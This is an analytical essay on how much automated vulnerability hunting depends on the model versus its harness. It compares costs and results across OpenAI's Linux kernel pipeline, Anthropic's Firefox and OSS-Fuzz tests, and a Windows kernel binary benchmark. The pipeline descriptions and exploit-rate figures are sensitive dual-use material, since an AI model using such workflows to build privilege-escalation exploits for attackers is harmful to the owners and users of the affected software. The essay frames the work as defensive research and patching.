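Teams had combined models with conventional tools well before Mythos. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, teams competed with complete automated systems that used language models alongside fuzzing and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Each team chose its own models and tools, so the final standings don't show how much of a system's performance came from its models and how much from its tools.

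RoboDuck, Theori's system in the competition, is still a useful example for thinking about costs. Conventional analysis proposed possible flaws, and a language model labelled each one "likely" or "unlikely". According to De Wachter and colleagues, RoboDuck ranked the possible flaws by the probability the model gave to "likely" and sent only the top fifth to its expensive agents.

Giving the agents only the top-ranked fifth cuts their work by 80%, but misses every real flaw in the rest. If that fifth contained 70% of the real flaws, the agents would find 3.5 times as many flaws per dollar as they would in a random selection of the same size. The saving is largest when the agents run on an expensive model, so a cheap ranking step can make a frontier model more attractive instead of replacing it.

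### Several models in one harness

The security company SRLabs divides code review between two models. An orchestrator writes the instructions and later merges the findings, while an executor, which runs locally, reads the code. Changing either model changed which vulnerabilities the system found, and it found more with two orchestrators' instructions than with either one's alone.

SRLabs also found that Claude Fable 5 was as good an orchestrator as Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5 has deliberate restrictions on security work. The orchestrator never receives the source code, so an organisation can keep its code private and still use a frontier model to plan the search. However, the local model's results then depend partly on the frontier model's instructions.

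Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, says its approach centres on the harness. When it tried different models on the same software, each found a different share of the bugs. But Cloudflare still runs the harness with whichever frontier model is currently best for the job.

### Which models gain from a better harness

On the nine planted bugs, the full pipeline raised the tiny model's recall by at least 78 percentage points. In the other tests that scored the same model in two harnesses, the better harness added about 5 to 49 points. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the experimenter compares, because including one badly designed harness or one very weak model exaggerates the importance of that factor. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites two tests in which the choice of harness changed scores by 24 and 27 points. It also cites a benchmark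 where scores differed by only 4.9 points across five harnesses but by 16.8 across twelve models. In the paper's own experiments, no harness was consistently best, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another.

Small models gain the most from a better harness if their failures come from habits it can correct, such as stopping too early or reading the wrong file, and less if they can't do the necessary reasoning. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) studied this in code repair, using harnesses improved by an automated search. Among the failures the researchers could detect, the new harnesses helped models avoid mistakes but never enabled a repair that the model couldn't have made otherwise. GPT-5-mini, the low-cost version of GPT-5, gained little in any of the eight programming languages, apparently because it made few of the mistakes that the harness could prevent.

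A vulnerability scanner's harness can also hand some of the reasoning to other tools. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error when the model can't, and a list of endpoints saves the model from having to find them. The more of the work these tools do, the less the choice of model should matter. But a large gain from a harness doesn't show that the choice matters less, since the same tools may help a frontier model just as much. Semgrep's June results include pipeline scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but not for any small model, so GPT-5.5's 41-point gain doesn't show whether a cheaper model would have done as well in the same pipeline.

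## The same pipeline with stronger and weaker models

Other experiments keep the harness fixed and change the model. The main ones come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell models.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline that found, exploited and wrote patches for 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel in one run. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. The run cost about $1.2 million at API prices, or $1,280 per flaw. The pipeline used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security work. Only approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber.

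In the pipeline, scout agents choose the parts of the kernel that look most worth examining, and analyst agents study them and propose flaws. Other agents try to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine, build an exploit for it, and write a patch. A post on a Russian Linux site by gagarin0 (2026), *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux*, gives the number of suspected flaws left after each step.

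| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Scouting | 5,034 pieces of code, about 2.8 million lines |
| Analysis | 2,308 suspected flaws |
| Validation | 1,724 flaws reproduced |
| Exploitability assessment | 948 distinct flaws with a working privilege-escalation exploit |
| Patching | 948 patches |

The scouts make by far the largest cut, leaving the analysts only those 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. Fort argues against this kind of selective reading by an expensive model. Despite being selective, it cost about 43 cents a line, while Fort's scan of FreeBSD covered 7.5 million lines for under $100.

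Validation removed a quarter of the suspected flaws before anyone reviewed them. Some of the removed reports may have described real flaws that the agents failed to trigger, so at least 75% of the analysts' reports were right. When clearbluejar scanned a FreeBSD directory with a small model, about 3% of the reports that passed triage were right. The two harnesses differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gap that wide greatly affects how much work it takes to check the reports.

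The exploitability step sorts flaws by how dangerous they are. A reproduced flaw without an exploit is still a bug that needs fixing. For 291 flaws, the agents built exploits that leak information instead of giving full control. They also built 1,169 privilege-escalation exploits for the 948 distinct flaws, so the 1,724 reproduced flaws may include duplicates.

People then checked every exploit and patch, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The API bill doesn't include that work, which would add between $50 and $500 to the $1,280 for each flaw at the rates Pesoli and colleagues assume.

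The agents tested their exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its usual defences on. Far fewer worked on the hardened set-up that Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest in exploiting the kernel. Only 21 of the privilege-escalation exploits succeeded there, though that is close to the 26 that all the contest's entrants had demonstrated in 2026.

### The price of finding without exploiting

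A defender may not want to pay for exploits. According to gagarin0, a successful exploit cost $359 on average, so the 1,169 exploits cost about $420,000 in total. The remaining $790,000 paid for the search, validation, patches and, probably, failed exploit attempts. That is under $460 per reproduced flaw, or $510 to $960 with a human check.

Fort's weekend scan of FreeBSD cost between $700 and $6,700 per bug, including review, if the three published bugs were the only real ones. The expensive model therefore wasn't clearly more expensive per confirmed flaw, even though it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The comparison is rough because Linux may contain more easily reproduced flaws, and Fort's scan may have found real bugs that nobody has published.

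### What the maintainers have fixed

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) overstates the facts. When OpenAI published its results, maintainers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing fixes for another 43, while 299 more were under public discussion. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, and planned to send the rest gradually.

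Those figures include work by other researchers and developers, so the pipeline wasn't the first to find every one of the 948 flaws. It is hard to say how many were already known, because public discussion of a flaw may have begun before the pipeline found it, afterwards, or as a result of OpenAI's report. Even if other people had found all 403 of the fixed, queued and discussed flaws first, 545 would remain.

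The patches also create work for maintainers, who have to read them even if a stronger model writes better ones. At the rate in Beale's data, 948 kernel fixes would lead to about 76 more fixes within two years.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness

OpenAI had run the pipeline in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship general model at the time. In the table, Sol's token price comes from thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, and GPT-6 Cyber's comes from *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

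| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Cyber, October |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| API cost | $514,000 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per exploited flaw | $3,100 | $1,280 |
| Price per million input tokens | $5 | $20 |
| Price per million output tokens | $30 | $100 |

The later run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on it, so the newer model exploited about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar.

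With the larger budget, Sol would have exploited about 390 flaws if the extra money had been as productive as the first $514,000. It would probably have been less productive, because it would have been spent on code that the scouts considered less promising or on rereading the same code. The unequal budgets therefore explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

A dollar buys a third to a quarter as many tokens from GPT-6 Cyber as from Sol. If OpenAI calculated both costs at list prices, the later run used roughly 30% to 40% fewer tokens and exploited eight to ten times as many flaws per token. In terms of the inputs Fort lists, the gain in intelligence per token outweighed the loss in tokens per dollar, which is the opposite of what Fort expects.

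The harness may have changed along with the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that both runs used the same research harness, but gagarin0 calls the July system only similar. Small improvements to the prompts over three months could have helped the later run. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber for tasks that general models tend to refuse, so Sol may have missed some flaws because it refused tasks rather than because it lacked skill.

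A larger difficulty is that the totals, 166 for Sol and 948 for GPT-6 Cyber, count only the flaws each model exploited, although OpenAI presents the comparison under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". GPT-6 Cyber built privilege-escalation exploits for 55% of the flaws it reproduced. If Sol managed the same share, it reproduced about 300 flaws, a sixth as many as GPT-6 Cyber. If Sol managed only 20%, it reproduced 830, nearly half as many, for less than half the money. The two models would then have been about equally good value for a defender who only wanted to find flaws.

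### Firefox bugs that the weaker model had found

Models can differ greatly in their ability to exploit vulnerabilities that have already been found. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla has since fixed. Carlini and colleagues then asked the model to turn them into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

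The weaker model found the flaws in this experiment, so the results are not evidence against its ability to detect them. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also differed in exploiting the FreeBSD flaw that Fort later gave to small models. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit it only with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need.

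The 181 successes are attempts, not distinct vulnerabilities, so a few bugs that Mythos exploited repeatedly could account for many of them. Mythos Preview was also several times as expensive per token as Opus 4.6. Neither point matters much to the result. Even if ten Opus attempts had cost as much as one Mythos attempt, Opus would have been far behind because its success rate was near zero.

Fort can accept all of this, since the thesis is about finding zero-days rather than exploiting them.

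### A thousand open-source projects

Anthropic's other comparison is more informative about discovery because it includes easier results as well as hard ones. Carlini and colleagues regularly run their models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. They grade the worst crash the model causes in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program.

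| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

At the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as either of the older models. At the top tier, it took control of ten fully patched programs, while the older models took control of none. Its advantage is therefore much smaller in finding faults than in fully exploiting them. A basic crash isn't always a vulnerability, but it shows that the model found a fault.

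On this test, Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a more expensive model of the same generation. Results improved with the next generation.

Each model got the same number of runs, not the same budget. In HoF-Bench, four passes found about one and a half times as many flaws as one. With the same increase here, four runs of Opus would cause 370 to 400 crashes. If the runs were independent and every entry point equally hard, they would cause about 1,000. Models often miss the same flaws on repeated runs, so 1,000 is much too high, but the true number could be anywhere in between. Four runs of a cheaper model might well have matched Mythos on basic crashes, but they would almost certainly not have produced ten complete takeovers.

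### Better models at finding flaws

Other comparisons suggest that newer models are also better at discovery, though less consistently. AI Beat (2026) describes an unusually simple search of the Linux kernel by Carlini. He used a short script to give Claude one source file at a time, tell it the file probably contained a bug, and ask it for a vulnerability. Opus 4.6 found substantially more confirmed flaws than earlier Claude models. Because the harness was so minimal, most of the difference must come from the model.

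According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla's rating makes this good evidence that the model is skilled at finding vulnerabilities. It doesn't show how much better the model is than a weaker one, which might have found many of the same 81.

In an outside test by Irregular, which evaluates models for security risks, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol added less than its reputation would suggest. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers attacks on widely used systems, and GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found. Irregular reports each success rate with the harness that worked best, which is arguably fairer than using one harness for everything because no harness suits every model.

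Specialised models aren't always better at finding vulnerabilities either. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, against Sol. The security company Penligent reports that the specialised model was better at exploiting known flaws and, in an internal test, at finding new ones and judging their severity. But it didn't keep that lead in a test where the agent gets a whole repository and earns credit for severe findings, working demonstrations and good reports.

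GPT-6 Cyber's lead over its parent model, GPT-6 Astra, is also modest. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a specified vulnerability, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, a version of Astra that refuses less often scored 42.4%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. That version of Astra costs half as much per token as GPT-6 Cyber. Astra also solved more problems than GPT-6 Cyber in Irregular's tests. Most of the improvement since GPT-5.6 Cyber therefore seems to come from a better general model, with specialised training adding a little on some tasks.

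### Twelve times the price

According to gentic.news, Mythos scored 9.55 points without human help on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.30. The Mythos runs cost about $36,428 for 122 attempts, or about $300 each, while the GPT-5.5 runs cost $3,075 for 123 attempts, or about $25 each.

GPT-5.5 therefore scored about five times as many points per dollar, but a buyer can't combine several half-finished exploits into a finished one. Even in its better mode, GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on only two targets, though more attempts might raise that number somewhat. The argument for spreading the money over many cheap attempts is stronger for finding flaws than for building exploits, because every additional flaw counts in full and a missed one carries no penalty.

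Therefore, none of these experiments compares models at equal cost. OpenAI's comes closest because it reports the cost of each run. The stronger model still did better after adjusting for spending, but the adjustment assumes that costs grow in proportion to results, and the count includes only exploited flaws.

### The case for the system and the case for the model

Supporters of Fort's thesis can point out that OpenAI built a pipeline to find bugs in Linux, with much the same steps that Fort had described in April, rather than just asking its best model to find them. The reliable numbers come from the virtual machines that test each suspected flaw. Sol exploited 166 kernel flaws in the July run, even though thezvi describes it as still short of Mythos. A company with a good pipeline could get valuable results without access to the strongest model.

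That shows a pipeline is useful, but not that it matters more than the model. To measure how much the pipeline contributes, OpenAI would have to run GPT-6 Cyber on the same code with only a simple prompt. Some evidence suggests that strong models need less help than OpenAI gave them. Anthropic's harness for Mythos ranks files and checks reports, but its central instruction amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan found a new vulnerability in the Linux kernel in 2025 using OpenAI's o3 without tools or agent software. However, Heelan was already auditing that part of the kernel, so an expert had chosen where to look.

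The labs' results do count against a stronger version of the thesis, that a good enough system makes the choice of model unimportant. With the system held roughly constant, a better model exploited more flaws per dollar, so the owner of a good pipeline who stayed with Sol would have paid more for each exploit.

These results are much weaker evidence against cheap models, because they mostly compare one expensive model with another. Sol was a flagship when OpenAI ran it, and Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best public model. A very cheap model might do badly as an analyst but still be good enough as a scout, where a false alarm takes up only some of the analyst's time. Automatic validation would also help it more than it would help a frontier model, because its reports contain more mistakes. Tests on Windows kernel binaries have compared large and cheap models directly.

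## Large and cheap models compared on Windows kernel binaries

The DeepBinary benchmark gives large and cheap models the same task and credits only bugs they can demonstrate. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search twelve components of the Windows 11 kernel, including file-system drivers and parts of the network stack. Each model had one campaign per component, ending after the model had written three million tokens, including reasoning. The prompt named the component and asked for every distinct crash, but gave no hint about where to look or what kind of flaw to expect.

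### Working without source code

Microsoft ships these components as binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Compilation discards the comments and most of the names and data types that help a reader understand what the code is for. A disassembler turns the instructions back into readable text, and the usual tools also reconstruct approximate source code. But where the original source had a named field, the reconstruction may show only a read from memory 24 bytes past some address.

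The model also has to find the flawed code by itself. HoF-Bench supplied a few source files, including the flawed one, while a DeepBinary component contains 1,097 to 34,984 functions. Once a model suspects a flaw, it must write a program or build a disk image that crashes a running copy of Windows from an ordinary user's account.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, August 2026) found that skill with source code didn't yet carry over to binaries. The best of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved only 31.5% of the test programs. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results on the same benchmark, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on one attempt and the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0%.

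DeepBinary's grading system repeats each crash on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. GPT-6 Sol then judges whether the model's explanation fits the crash and whether two reports describe the same bug. Sol is also one of the seven models compared, and an OpenAI grant supported the study. Favouritism probably explains little of the result, because the replays establish whether a crash is real and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same verdicts as Sol on test reports with known answers. Human reviewers corrected 10 of the 334 verdicts in the comparison.

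### Total finds and finds per dollar

Precision in this table is the share of a model's reports that describe a valid bug it hadn't already reported. The costs cover the models' tokens but not the virtual machines or the grading.

| Model | Open-weight | Unique bugs | Precision | Total cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 116 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 56 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
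| Grok 4.7 | No | 25 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 19 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 15 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 13 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 4 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

Sol found the most bugs by a wide margin, but DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug. Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, found the fewest bugs but had the second-lowest cost per bug. Opus 5 found the second-most bugs but ranked sixth on cost per bug. GLM-5.3 has open weights, yet it cost more than Sol to run and had the highest cost per bug of all. However, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found it strong at building exploits.

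The table compares one campaign per model and component, so small differences could be due to chance. Three repeated sets of Sol's campaigns differed by up to 21% of their average. Variation of that size makes the order of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM uncertain, but not Sol's lead over them.

DeepSeek's 79% precision is far better than a small model's roughly 3% on the FreeBSD network directory, probably because DeepBinary requires a crash with every report. If a person checked every report at $50 each, finding a bug would cost $74 with DeepSeek and $97 with Sol. Above about $360 a check, Sol would be cheaper, since a slightly smaller share of its reports fail. But automatic replays remove many of the bad reports before anyone has to read them, which favours DeepSeek.

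Cost per bug is the wrong measure for a buyer who values each bug at much more than either model's cost per bug. Sol cost $4,110 more than DeepSeek and found 97 more bugs, or about $42 per extra bug. Kim and colleagues valued each bug at the maximum that Microsoft's bounty programme offers for its type, which gives $296,500 for Sol's bugs and $68,000 for DeepSeek's. Actual payments would probably be lower, but even much lower payments would justify the extra $4,110.

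### Bugs that nobody had fixed

DeepSeek comes closer to Sol on the bugs that matter most to Fort's claim about zero-days. Kim and colleagues reran every crash on a Windows build nine months newer than the one the models had searched. Of DeepSeek's 19 bugs, 13 still crashed the newer build, compared with 46 of Sol's 116. Sol therefore found about six times as many bugs as DeepSeek overall, but about 3.5 times as many that still worked on the newer build, and it cost 21 times as much.

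Most of the surviving bugs only crash the machine or leak information. Across all seven models, only ten could plausibly let an attacker run code or gain privileges. Sol and DeepSeek each found four of those ten. The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that a cheap model finds only unimportant bugs.

Microsoft had published fixes for up to seven of the 19 bugs DeepSeek found, and five of the 116 Sol found, before each model's release. The models may therefore have recalled these bugs from their training data. Excluding them raises DeepSeek's cost to about $17 a bug, which is still less than half of Sol's.

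Sol's advantage also depends heavily on the component. Three drivers that read disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 finds, and Sol found 99 bugs in them to DeepSeek's 11. In the other nine components, Sol and Opus 5 each found 17 and DeepSeek found 8. For a buyer interested in, say, the network stack, the gap would therefore be much smaller than in the totals.

### Would twenty cheap searches match Sol?

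Sol's single set of campaigns cost as much as nearly 21 full sets of DeepSeek campaigns would. The simplest way to spend that money would be to run each DeepSeek campaign longer, but the data make that look unpromising.

| Model | New bugs in first million tokens | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |

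DeepSeek sent six reports in the last million tokens, but only two described new bugs. Sol found more bugs in that stretch than DeepSeek or Grok did in their whole campaigns. The higher price seems to pay partly for the ability to keep finding new bugs over a long search.

Starting a new campaign differs from running one longer because the new campaign may cover other functions and ideas. For 21 sets to reach 116 bugs, each set after the first would have to add about five bugs that no earlier set had found, or roughly a quarter of the 19 it would find in total.

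Kim and colleagues never reran DeepSeek, but they ran eleven sets of Sol campaigns to test different tools, with two million tokens per component. On average, a set found 29 bugs that still crashed the newer build, and the eleven sets together found 125 different ones, over four times as many. If DeepSeek's results varied as much between reruns, eleven sets would find about 80 bugs for $2,300, and 21 sets could come close to Sol's 116.

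That estimate is probably generous to DeepSeek. Sol's sets used different tools, which should make their results more varied, and DeepSeek may be able to find fewer bugs in total, however many times it runs. It found none in the main Windows file-system driver, where Sol found 32. Still, this benchmark leaves a serious possibility that many cheap runs could make up the difference, and a few hundred dollars would be enough to start testing it.

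Even the best model, Sol, missed most of the known vulnerabilities in the searched build. Microsoft fixed 228 of them between January and September 2026. Only 58 of those fixes blocked any of the seven models' crashes, and 37 of the 58 blocked one of Sol's.

A mixture of models might do better than repeated runs of one model, as it did by a small margin in HoF-Bench. In the seven-model comparison, only 16 of the 70 distinct bugs that still crashed the newer build appeared in more than one model's reports. Adding DeepSeek to a Sol search would raise the cost by only 5%.

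### Reading the faulty function and reporting nothing

Kim and colleagues also logged which functions each model opened. These logs are a test of Fort's assumption that an adequate model will recognise a flaw once it reaches the right code. The 248 finds trace back to 154 faulty functions. GLM opened 113 of these and reported new bugs in 13. Luna opened 73 and reported bugs in 4. Opus 5 opened 90 and reported bugs in 52.

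On average, each model opened only 9% to 27% of the functions in a component but 47% to 89% of the faulty ones, so the weaker models weren't looking in the wrong places. Across all campaigns, the number of functions a model opened had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the number of bugs it found.

Strong models also missed bugs in functions they had opened. GLM found one bug in a function that all six other models had opened within their first 58,000 tokens. For 77 of the 110 finds still present in the newer build, at least one other model had opened the same function by the same point in its own campaign but never reported a bug there.

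This is a problem for the lost-keys analogy, because the agents opened vulnerable functions and still missed the bugs. But they chose what to read and for how long, so they may not have studied those functions closely. A harness that made DeepSeek or Luna examine every function in turn could find more bugs.

A model may also suspect the right flaw and fail to demonstrate it. Kim and colleagues break each total into three factors:

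unique bugs = experiments × crashes per experiment × unique bugs per crash

Sol ran 13,283 experiments on the virtual machines. About 3.2% caused a crash, with 27 new bugs per hundred crashes. GLM ran about 12,600 experiments, but only 0.6% caused a crash. Kimi had more crashes than GLM, 129 to 76, but reported only 12 new bugs per hundred crashes. Kimi's score may be somewhat too low, because ten of its reports failed only because the demonstration took too long to build.

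### Small local models on known bugs

Telling models what the bug is makes it clearer how much of the difficulty lies in building the demonstration. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small models this way, using twelve configurations of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. The models received the source code of ten programs and a written description of one flaw in each, and had to produce a file that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. Each configuration tried every task three times.

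The runs succeeded 85% of the time on six easier tasks and 19% of the time on four harder ones. Even the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 14 of its 18 runs on the easier tasks, although on two of those tasks almost any file causes the crash. Neither it nor the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in any run on the harder tasks.

In almost all the runs that the researchers examined, including failures, the model named the right function and had the right idea about the flaw. This is weak evidence that the models can discover flaws, since the description revealed much of the answer. The models failed when turning the idea into a working file. On one image-format task, a model submitted 27 unsuccessful files before it found that the first byte of each was wrong, which had made the program reject them before reaching the flaw. Another model submitted 243 files with the same mistake and never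 found it.

Submitting more files within a run helped little. About half of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first file, but from the third file onwards, each had about a 3% chance of success. The later figure is lower partly because the easy tasks had already been solved. Starting a new run could still help. One model failed 243 times on a task in one run but solved it in another, where it happened to start with the correct first byte.

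Newer small models did much better on the hard tasks, where the success rate rose from 7% for the Qwen3.5 models to 33% for Qwen3.6 and 50% for Qwen3.8. At 27 billion parameters, the one size all three generations share, the newer models made more than twice as many tool calls per run. The gap between small and large models is therefore still shrinking, seemingly partly because the small ones work longer on each task.

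### Taking the disassembler away

The tool experiments measure how much Sol's results depend on its harness. Each figure is for a set of twelve campaigns of two million tokens each. The first three rows are averages of three sets, and each of the other rows comes from one set.

| Tools given to GPT-6 Sol | Unique bugs |
|---|---|
| Binary Ninja, a commercial disassembler | 87 |
| IDA Pro, another commercial one | 85 |
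| Ghidra, the free one used in the main test | 70 |
| Ghidra, without the names of functions and data | 44 |
| No disassembler server | 23 |

Sol's finds fell by 67% when the disassembler server was removed. Sol could still read machine instructions through the debugger, but it found nothing in six of the twelve campaigns. The commercial tools led to about a fifth to a quarter more finds than Ghidra, perhaps because they name many more of the data fields in the code they reconstruct. Most of that gain came from two components, so it may not hold in general.

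One tool made a threefold difference, but the choice of model had a larger effect. At two million tokens, Sol had found 23 bugs without the server, while DeepSeek had found 17, GLM 8 and Kimi 7 with Ghidra available. Although these models and Luna all ran in OpenAI's Codex, their totals at three million tokens ranged from 4 to 116.

That result is evidence against the idea that the system matters more than the model, but it isn't a test of the kind of system Fort recommends. DeepBinary deliberately prescribes no strategy, so no step ranks functions, requires a second look or passes promising suspicions to a stronger model. Codex may also suit OpenAI's models better than the others. No one has tested DeepSeek with Sol's budget in a pipeline designed for Windows drivers.

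### One Windows search, repeated on open-weight models

A practitioner's experience suggests that open-weight models can do well on Windows binaries when someone guides them. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026), who tested nano-analyzer under the name clearbluejar, describes a search with Claude Opus 4.8 that found two memory-safety bugs in a high-privilege Windows service. The first confirmation took 76 minutes, including about an hour setting up the tools and 13 minutes reading reconstructed code. Microsoft has since fixed both bugs, which other researchers had also found.

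McIntosh then tried the same hunt with open-weight models. GLM succeeded without help, most of the others needed a hint, and most built a working demonstration. McIntosh already knew where the bugs were, so the hints may have revealed a lot, as Fort's hint about wraparound did. GLM's unaided success is better evidence, but it concerns only one service, which was known to contain a bug. In DeepBinary, GLM found nothing in seven of the twelve components.

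## What the claim would mean for frontier labs as businesses

If the harness creates most of the value, a security company with a good one can treat models as interchangeable and buy tokens from whichever lab currently offers the best deal. The labs then compete on the price of tokens, and the security company keeps the difference between what customers pay and what the search costs. Restricting access to a model would give little protection, because people with an ordinary model and a good harness could find the same flaws.

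There is a good case on the other side. Labs can build harnesses too. A better model can improve any harness that uses it, so even a lab's competitors have a reason to buy it. Some buyers will pay a high price for bugs that only the best model finds.

Harnesses could also become cheap, and then neither side would earn much. AISLE released nano-analyzer for free, and AgentFlow showed that a language model can design a harness by itself. If anyone can assemble a good scanner, most of the savings would go to the owners of the code being scanned.

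### What a stronger model is worth

A buyer can compare a strong model with a cheaper alternative like this:

worth of the stronger model = value of the extra bugs it finds − its extra cost

The cost should include checking the reports. The result is roughly how much a lab could raise its price before the buyer would do better with the alternative.

On the Windows kernel benchmark, GPT-6 Sol found 97 more bugs than DeepSeek and cost $4,110 more. If each bug is worth $500 to the buyer, Sol is worth about $44,000 more than DeepSeek, before the cost of checking. If each is worth $40, Sol isn't worth the extra money.

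The answer also depends on the buyer's alternatives. Eleven sets of DeepSeek searches might find about 80 bugs for $2,300, which would cut Sol's advantage to about $16,000. If another lab sold a model that found 110 bugs at Sol's price, Sol would find only six more, worth $3,000. A lab can be far ahead of every small model and still have little power to raise its price if a rival lab is close behind.

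The value of a bug is hard to estimate. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, reported that attackers had exploited just 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). The other 99% may still have been worth fixing, since nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will pick. The exploited flaws include one in ActiveMQ, a messaging program from the Apache Software Foundation. VulnCheck says a researcher found it with help from Claude.

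### AISLE's public record

AISLE's discoveries are the main evidence that a security company can compete with the labs. The total was 287 CVEs in July 2026, and AISLE now reports 381 CVEs in 105 projects, including 186 rated high or critical.

The OpenSSL results are the most impressive. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that the company found all twelve zero-days in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release. By Fort's count, AISLE found 20 of the 23 zero-days across three releases from September 2025 to April 2026. The April advisories credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported.

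Fifteen of those 20 flaws were public before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a company didn't need Mythos to find serious flaws in heavily studied code. The five-to-one score in April is weaker evidence because, as Fort concedes, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL it searched.

AISLE's record also doesn't separate the contribution of small models from that of larger ones. Fort writes that AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and got its best results with other companies' models. He doesn't say which, and they may have been among the strongest on sale. The record therefore supports the claim that a good system can do without one particular frontier model, but it doesn't show that cheap models produced the results, or how much of its income AISLE paid to labs.

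### The Berkeley census

The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps a public count of CVEs found by AI agents. In *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, AISLE co-founder Vlcek puts the count at hundreds per quarter.

In June 2026, Fort reported that AISLE ranked first in three of the census's eight categories: total confirmed vulnerabilities, variety of vulnerability types, and coverage of the types MITRE considers most dangerous. Anthropic and Google each led one category. In a later post, Fort wrote that AISLE was ahead of Anthropic in four categories, now including the number of critical zero-days.

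An outside count is better evidence than a company's own tally. But a company with more CVEs will usually have found more types of flaw, so leading in several categories is less impressive than it sounds. The rankings also don't adjust for how much each company spent or how many projects it searched.

The census probably undercounts the flaws found by labs, too, because it includes only public CVEs. Labs often find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, as OpenAI did in the Linux kernel.

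The choice of what to count can matter a lot, as the FreeBSD results show. Fort's claim that AISLE matched Anthropic there rests on three CVEs each. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers confirmed 34 FreeBSD vulnerabilities and built working privilege-escalation demonstrations for seven. Because OpenAI confirmed them itself, the 34 aren't equivalent to 34 CVEs. Even so, readers can infer little from the tie between AISLE and Anthropic about how either compares with OpenAI.

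### Seven months of scans at curl

The best public comparison of tools comes from curl, because its maintainers judge everyone's reports. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, describes the first Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. By then, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

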